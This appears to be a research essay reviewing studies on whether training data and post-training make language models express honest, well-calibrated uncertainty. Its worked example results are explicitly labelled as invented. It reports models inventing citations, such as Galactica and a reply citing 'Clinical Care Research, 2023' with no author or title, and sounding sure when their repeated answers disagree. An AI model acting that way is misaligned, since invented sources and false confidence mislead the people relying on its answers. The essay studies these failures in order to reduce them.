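Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 2,500 synthetic documents and another on about as many questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals. Another model scored both copies' replies to 26 questions.

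| Ordinary examples seen afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on the documents initially gave much better results, although the comparison was uneven because they gave the model about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 ordinary post-training examples. Both the 5,000 examples and the 2,500 pretraining documents are tiny amounts by commercial standards.

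The same study also compared two sets of training documents. One stressed animal welfare without mentioning AI. The other stated that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. Models trained on the second set were noticeably more compassionate. If honesty works the same way, well-reasoned pages that don't mention AI would have less effect than pages about an AI that reasons well.

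The documents would score badly on a rubric for cited evidence. Brazilek and Tidmarsh generated them from a template that announces recent research from leading institutions and fills in the details at random from lists, including a list of 50 institutions. They found that such appeals to authority were especially effective at increasing compassion. So a developer could instil a good value with text that uses evidence badly, and a model trained on enough of it might learn to use evidence badly too, though they did not test for this.

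Training for general helpfulness can damage a model's dispositions more than training on an unrelated skill. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model midtrained on 3,000 rows of compassion data. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general helpfulness examples and another on 5,000 coding examples. The table shows scores on 30 English questions, including scores for two of the test's 13 categories. The epistemic humility category tests whether the model avoids unwarranted certainty while still offering a reasoned view. The control questions check that it doesn't show concern for things that plainly can't feel.

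| Model | Overall | Epistemic humility | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 60.2% | 100% | 56% |
| After helpfulness training | 35.7% | 50% | 22% |
| After coding training | 65.2% | 100% | 78% |

Helpfulness training clearly reduced compassion. Coding training raised it slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness data interferes with the instilled values because both concern how to answer people's questions, and that coding uses largely separate parts of the model.

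Another possible explanation is that the helpfulness data was poor. It has documented typos, factual errors and badly written answers, and the low control score suggests that the model got worse in general. Seawell and colleagues respond with a second experiment, which used reinforcement learning and a different helpfulness collection. Compassion again fell further after helpfulness training, to 15.4%, than after coding training, to 30.3%. But this time coding also cut the score by about half, so it did not usefully preserve compassion. The two runs also used different programs to award the rewards.

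The humility scores are hard to interpret, though they look alarming for anyone hoping to instil honest reasoning, partly because each category covers only some of the 30 questions. On a second test, of moral reasoning under uncertainty, the helpfulness-trained model again did worse than the coding model on "epistemic humility" (50% against 93%) but better on "intellectual humility" (73% against 40%). Neither measure tests whether the model can identify gaps in its knowledge.

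The paper also shows a failure that matters more here, a citation that the reader couldn't easily check. Someone caring for a grandmother with dementia asked how to cope with her repeated questions. The helpfulness-trained model replied that certain techniques could reduce agitation "by as much as 50%" and cited "Clinical Care Research, 2023", with no author or title.

### Galactica: scientific text and invented references

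Meta's *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a trial of training a model mainly on academic text. The team trained models with up to 120 billion parameters on 106 billion tokens, 83% of which came from 48 million scientific papers. Most of the rest was code, encyclopedias and other reference works. The team put special markers around every citation so that a user could ask the model for a reference by adding the opening marker after a sentence.

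Scientific text helped a little with truthfulness. The largest Galactica model chose the correct answer to 26% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM, two larger models trained on general text. But 26% is very poor, and the Galactica models with up to 6.7 billion parameters scored only 19%. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a model's difficulty with this test doesn't come from its data alone.

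About half of Galactica's references were wrong. Given the name of a concept, the largest model produced the paper that introduced it 52% of the time for machine learning and 69% of the time for other sciences. Given a passage from a real paper and asked for the missing citation, it was right 37% of the time. The search systems the team compared it with did worse, scoring between 2% and 31%. However, a language model can make up a title, while a search system returns a real paper even when it fails.

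Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica and took it down three days later. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* described the model's output as "authoritative-sounding scientific nonsense". According to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*, some of its citations named real authors but linked to papers that did not exist. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* quotes the company's statement that it had "paused the demo for now".

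The way Galactica learned to cite may explain part of this. Scientists add a citation where they have a source, so an opening citation marker in the training text almost always led to a real reference. Writers without a source leave the citation out, which gave the model little chance to learn what to do when no source exists. A user who typed the marker after a false claim created a case that the training text hardly ever contained. Upweighting well-cited pages would repeat this problem, since finished pages seldom record searches that found nothing.

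Galactica is only weak evidence against upweighting careful text. Meta chose its papers for being scientific and did not score them for reasoning. Meta also did not train a comparable model on ordinary text, so it is unclear how much of Galactica's nonsense came from the corpus and how much was normal for a 2022 model without today's post-training. But Galactica does show that a model trained on tens of millions of papers, nearly all of them full of citations and cautious phrases, can still make up sources.

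### The experiment that is missing

None of these teams upweighted ordinary documents that had scored well for evidence, hedging and treatment of opposing views, and there may be no published experiment that has. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a position paper whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, lists low epistemic humility among the failures of current models. It names filtering and upweighting training data as possible technical directions but reports no experiment of this kind.

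The missing experiment could apply the four-version test from the speed hump example to whole collections of pages. The developer would score a corpus twice, once with the draft rubric and once for academic style alone, and build four sets from the results:

| | Plain style | Academic style |
|---|---|---|
| **Average reasoning** | Ordinary plain pages | Ordinary academic pages |
| **Careful reasoning** | Careful plain pages | Careful academic pages |

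Each set would hold 1% of the corpus. For each set, a developer would train one model on the corpus with that set's pages appearing five times, which raises the set to about 4.8% of the training mix. That is several times the share that was enough for the synthetic documents about AI. The ordinary academic pages are the essential control, because without them the developer could not tell whether an improvement came from better reasoning or from more scholarly prose.

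The four sets have to match in every other respect, including topic, page length and kind of document, such as opinion, news and how-to pages. The mix of kinds matters because changing it affects the model's general ability. All four sets should exclude pages about AI, which can change a model's behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to check the references in the careful sets, or forged evidence would count as good reasoning.

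Training two more models would make the results easier to interpret, one on the natural mix with no upweighting and the other on synthetic documents about an AI that admits what it doesn't know. If the synthetic documents made the assistant more honest and the careful pages did not, the likely problem would be that the assistant doesn't easily pick up habits from human authors.

Testing should start before post-training. A model at that stage only continues text, so the researchers would need to place each question in a suitable document, such as a column in which an expert answers readers and sometimes admits to not knowing. They would test again after ordinary post-training, and once more after post-training on answers rewritten to show careful reasoning, since results from Minder and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between post-training and pretraining can hide what the model learned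 in pretraining.

The main test would mix unanswerable questions, such as those from Şenol and colleagues, with questions the model can answer. Other tests would measure the Brier score of its stated confidence, check whether the references it gives exist, and have raters judge whether it states the best objection to its own argument. The researchers should word every question both plainly and academically. If a model is careful only when the question sounds scholarly, it has probably learned to link honesty with academic style. A separate test should check whether a model that learns a hedged claim keeps the hedge.

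These invented results illustrate that the answerable questions matter as much as the unanswerable ones. Each figure is the share of questions on which the model hedged or refused.

| Upweighted pages | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plain | 30% | 10% |
| Ordinary academic | 38% | 19% |
| Careful plain | 37% | 10% |
| Careful academic | 45% | 20% |

On the unanswerable questions, the effects in percentage points are:

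- Reasoning: ½ × [(37 − 30) + (45 − 38)] = 7
- Style: ½ × [(38 − 30) + (45 − 37)] = 8

The academic pages made the model doubtful about everything, while the careful pages made it doubtful where it had reason to be. On the answerable questions, academic style had an effect of 9.5 points and careful reasoning 0.5. Academic style seems slightly more useful on the unanswerable questions, so testing only those would have favored the wrong pages.

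With 3,000 questions, a figure of 30% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone. Two models trained the same way could easily differ by more than that, so each of the six conditions would need at least three runs. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each full run. At $2 an hour, 18 runs would cost about $720,000. Changing only the midtraining, which was about a tenth of their training, would cut this to roughly $65,000, and others could start from models the team has released. The cheaper version could show that careful pages help. If it found no effect, the full version would still be worth running, because the reflections of Minder and colleagues changed a model's priorities only when they were included from the beginning of training.

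## Hedged text: what models absorb from it and how they express doubt

In the beetroot passage, the juice "probably" eases cramps. A model trained on many pages like it might learn such claims with the same doubt. It might also learn the claims without the doubt, or write "probably" more often without being any less sure. The alignment pretraining experiment showed that training documents can change what a model does, but it doesn't show which of these effects a hedged page would have.

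### Whether a warning stays attached to its claim

*Negation Neglect* (May 2026) studies fine-tuning on documents that present a claim and flag it as false. Belief in the claims rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% afterwards. Without the flags, it rose to 92.4%, so the flags prevented only about 4% of the increase.

Putting the negation inside the claim, as in "Beetroot juice does not cure cramps", helped greatly. "The following statement is false. Beetroot juice cures cramps" puts the negation outside the claim, so the text still contains the whole false sentence.

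Training may explain the difference, because it makes each next word in a document more probable. When a separate warning precedes a false claim, training still makes the words of the claim more probable. When the negation is inside the claim, the model has to predict "not" at the point where the claim would otherwise become false.

If a model can learn a claim as true from documents that call it false, a phrase like "may be true" is unlikely to do much to prevent that. Models will probably retain hedges inside the claim, such as "probably eases", better than doubts in a separate sentence, such as "The trial ran for only six weeks, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts." The draft rubric gives its highest mark for confidence to writers who explain what the doubt is about. That explanation usually takes a separate sentence, so the rubric may favor hedging that helps human readers most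 but that models lose most easily.

### Markers with a track record

Models can also learn to treat a marker as a sign of reliability. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. They gave famous people aliases and wrote short definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a meaningless marker and "xyz" is the alias for Cleopatra.

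In the first stage, the model saw definitions of aliases, each with one of two markers, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one marker always agreed with the answers, so if the definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the other marker always disagreed. In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases with both markers, but no questions. When the team tested it on the new aliases, its answers followed the definitions with the reliable marker more closely. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the model had carried over what it learned about the markers.

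The marker could outweigh the evidence on a particular claim. When the team made each marker accurate for only 95% of its definitions, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable marker more than true ones with the unreliable marker. When the markers did not predict whether a definition was true, the model ignored them.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effects as small but significant, and tested them only on toy data. They were also puzzled that the model, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, did better on definitions with a marker it had never seen than on those with the reliable marker. So the model did not simply learn to believe whatever followed the reliable marker.

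The two studies seem to conflict, since warnings in plain English did very little while meaningless strings had an effect. But the model had evidence about what the strings signaled. In the first stage, thousands of answers contradicted the unreliable definitions, so relying on those definitions made the model's predictions worse. When a document calls its own claim false, absorbing the claim doesn't make the model's predictions worse unless other training text contradicts the claim.

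The effect sizes are also compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the gap between two markers, and a model that absorbs most of both kinds of claim can still show a small gap. Their model took up some of the unreliable definitions in the first stage, even though this slightly hurt its answers. The gap between flagged and unflagged claims in *Negation Neglect* was also small, at 3.8 points.

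A further experiment suggests that even a negation inside the claim may work only partly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random markers with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked who an alias was, but not when asked about details that follow from the person's identity, such as where they had lived.

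If other pages in a large corpus contradict hedged claims more often than plain ones, a model might learn to absorb new hedged claims more weakly. Nobody has shown this with ordinary web text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could treat conspiracy theories as reliable if enough pages support one another.

### A belief and a habit

Suppose a model has trained on hedged pages about beetroot juice, and a researcher asks it 20 times whether the juice eases cramps. If it flatly answers yes 12 times and no 8 times, it has learned the doubt but doesn't express it. If it answers "probably yes" all 20 times, it may have learned only to write "probably". An honest answer needs wording that matches the model's underlying confidence.

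Text by language models often contains hedges that don't reflect real doubt. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes genuine signs of an author's grounds for doubt from performed hesitancy, and reports a density of performed hesitancy of 0.114 in text written by language models, compared with 0.057 and 0.058 in two groups of human texts. A scorer that counted hedges could therefore rate synthetic documents above human ones, even if the synthetic documents contained no more real doubt.

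### Measuring the match

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compare a model's wording with its own confidence. They use an earlier measure by Gal Yona and colleagues that splits an answer into separate claims and gives each claim two scores from 0 to 1.

The decisiveness score is how sure the wording sounds to a judge model. The confidence score comes from asking the same question 20 more times. A judge marks each new answer 0 if it supports the original claim, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. Then:

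confidence = 1 − (total of the marks ÷ 20)

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and confidence

In an invented example, a user asks about an old lighthouse. The model replies that it opened in 1874 and that Ann Reed probably designed it.

| Claim | Support | Contradict | Neither | Confidence | Decisiveness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1874 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
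| Ann Reed designed it | 14 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The average gap is 0.30, so the answer scores 0.70. If the model had written that the lighthouse "may have opened in 1874" and the judge had scored that phrase 0.45, the answer would have scored about 0.98.

A model that gives the same false date in all 20 answers has a confidence of 1, so it earns full marks for stating the date without hedging. The same would be true of a model that had absorbed a false claim despite the warnings around it. Epistemic honesty therefore requires a model's wording to match its confidence, and its confidence to match its grounds for the claim.

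Liu and colleagues average the scores evenly across ten levels of confidence, because a model that is usually sure could otherwise score well by always sounding sure. Under this rule, a model that states everything with complete certainty scores about 0.5. A model that gives every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 has an average gap of 0.25 and scores 0.75. Blanket hedging therefore scores higher than blanket certainty, even though neither shows the reader which claims the model is more sure of. A developer who uses this score should also check that the model sounds more certain when it is more consistent.

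### What the tests found

Without special instructions, the 16 models that Liu and colleagues tested had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten sets of questions. A model that always sounded sure would score about the same, and most of the models did sound sure even when their repeated answers disagreed. With the best of several simple instructions to express uncertainty, the average scores were between 0.50 and 0.62.

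MetaFaith uses a language model to write a prompt that describes the assistant as good at judging its own certainty and gives examples of hedging. These prompts raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction. People preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time.

Some of this gain may come from hedging more in general. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple instruction and 0.75 with a MetaFaith prompt. A prompt with the hedging examples but no description of self-knowledge scored 0.68 or 0.69, about two-thirds of the gain. Blanket hedging would also score 0.75, so the score can't show how much of the improvement came from well-placed hedging.

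Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared how confident models' answers sounded with whether they were correct. They had people rate how confident hedged sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict those ratings. They then scored several models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, with and without an instruction to hedge when unsure.

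The calibration error in the table is the average gap between how confident answers sound and how often they are right. AUROC here measures how well the wording separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Calibration error, no instruction | Calibration error, told to hedge | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
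| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need prompting to express it. That fits Claude Sonnet 4 very well, but prompting hardly changed GPT-5's hedging, which improved substantially when the model reasoned for longer.

A model could also fail because it doesn't know which words go with which probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this by giving nine models prompts that each listed 100 simulated predictions of the probability of an event, such as a flood. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the phrases follow the order of the numbers, with a penalty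 for leaving phrases unused.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, far above most of the others, but only 0.37 on certainty. All nine models chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of how spread out the predictions were. Adding summary statistics to the prompt did not improve the scores, so the researchers attribute the problem to how the models choose words.

The certainty test may be too harsh. Near a probability of 50%, the standard deviation of the simulated predictions ranged from about 7 percentage points down to 1.6. A careful person might call all of these "somewhat certain" or better, and lose marks for it. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same choices against the variance of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The likelihood result is more useful here because it shows that at least one strong model can turn a probability into suitable words.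 A poor vocabulary is therefore unlikely to be the main reason such models sound too sure in ordinary answers.

### What a hedge means to its reader

People differ widely over what hedges mean, so any single number for a phrase hides their disagreement. According to Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, studies have found that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

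Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent each hedging phrase by a range of likely interpretations. For example, readers might take a model's "I'm fairly sure" to mean about 80%, when the model is right only 60% of the time it uses the phrase. The method would lower the target confidence to 60%, find phrases that readers understand as roughly 60%, and have a language model rewrite the answer with one of them. It improved calibration by up to 58% on questions similar to those used to set it up.

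Yeh and colleagues also report gains of up to 66% in "faithfulness", but they use the word differently from Liu and colleagues. They measure how little it would surprise a reader to learn whether the answer was right, regardless of the model's own confidence. Their method corrects the wording after the model has answered, so it doesn't teach the model when to hedge.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) argues that a model's hedges can be meaningful even if people would interpret them differently, as long as the model uses each one consistently for the same level of confidence. The study covers 13 models and 11 datasets. A developer could learn how a model uses its hedges and translate them, but an ordinary user reading "it is likely that" has no way of knowing if a model uses the phrase to mean 40% confidence.

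### Where overconfident wording comes from

Overconfident answers are easy to find. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

Some of the wording models use to express doubt probably comes from pretraining. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages. Their prompts in each language included five confident example answers and five doubtful ones, and the model had to use a similar phrase in its own answers.

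GPT-4o was about equally accurate in Japanese (77%) and Mandarin (76%). But 59% of its Japanese answers contained a weak phrase such as "I think", while 80% of its Mandarin answers contained a strong one. This roughly matches linguists' findings on how speakers of the two languages express certainty. The model seems to have picked up habits of speech that have little to do with its accuracy.

Across the five languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's answers with a strong phrase were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two smaller Llama models. The Llama models' answers were about equally accurate whether the phrase was weak or strong. The exact percentages are uncertain because the annotators' agreement on which phrases were weak or strong was only fair to moderate, with a kappa of 0.37 for Japanese and 0.26 for Mandarin.

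Ulmer and colleagues counted phrases of certainty and doubt in several kinds of text and found that their frequency varied greatly by kind. "100%" was very common in newspapers, often in quotations from people who were completely sure of something. Phrases that were common in these texts also tended to be common in the answers of six commercial models, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. The researchers don't know whether the models trained on these particular texts. The pattern suggests that changing the mix of pretraining documents could change how often a model hedges, but it gives no evidence that the hedges would appear in the right places.

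Social setting also affects how models express doubt. Ulmer and colleagues asked the models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles. In a neutral setting, most models used few expressions of confidence, but when a model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty. People also hedge more with those of higher status, so the models may have learned to hedge to be polite as well as to express uncertainty. A scorer that treats every hedge as a sign of uncertainty would upweight deferential letters as well as careful reports.

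Post-training seems to push models towards certainty. Ulmer and colleagues examined 10,000 conversations from each of four collections that developers use for fine-tuning. Phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it in every collection except the one used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model. This evidence is modest, because in three of the collections most of the phrases were neutral or ambiguous.

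The evidence on preference training is stronger. In this step, a reward model trained on people's choices between answers scores the assistant's replies. Ulmer and colleagues cite Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that reward models gave the highest scores to plain statements, lower scores to statements with added certainty, and negative scores to hedged ones. EMBER's judges also tended to mark hedged answers down. A model trained on such scores learns that hedging lowers its reward, however much hedged text was in its pretraining data.

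The results from Liu and colleagues can be used to compare models before and after post-training. The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu 3 8B from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and released copies after each step of post-training. The last column gives the correlation between how decisive a model sounded and how confident it was, calculated from averages for whole sets of questions.

| Model | Score, no instruction | Score, best instruction | Correlation of wording with confidence |
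|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after example conversations | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after rewards for verified answers | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta's own post-training) | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

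In the Llama family, the base model's wording matched its confidence fairly well, but this link was gone by the end of preference training. Qwen's base model had almost no such link, and averages over sets of questions may not reflect what happens on single answers. Post-training may have removed a useful property from Llama, but the comparison doesn't show that base models generally have it.

Tulu 3's score rose at each training stage, from 0.52 to 0.55 overall, but only with the best instruction. Without instruction, it fell slightly. Liu and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the rise, but later training seems to have made the model a little better at hedging when asked and no more likely to hedge unasked.

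### Hedges matched to the model's own doubt

A developer can also directly train a model to match its wording to its confidence. Tao and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B each of 200 questions ten times and used the variation in its answers to assign each question one of five confidence levels. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 answers worded to suit their question's confidence level.

On a different set of factual questions, without any instruction to hedge, calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. The gains were much smaller on new SimpleQA questions, where calibration error fell from 0.78 to 0.76 and AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58, below the 0.66 that the original model reached when told to hedge.

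Hedges on web pages don't match a model's own uncertainty in this way. The beetroot passage uses "probably" because one small trial supports its claim, while a model may have read fifty trials on the subject or none. A model trained on the passage learns where the author was unsure, but not where it should be unsure itself. The labels that Tao and colleagues used do contain that information, but only for one model at one moment. If the developer later trains the model on more medical papers, it may become sure of things that its fine-tuning taught it to doubt, and someone would have to ask the questions again.
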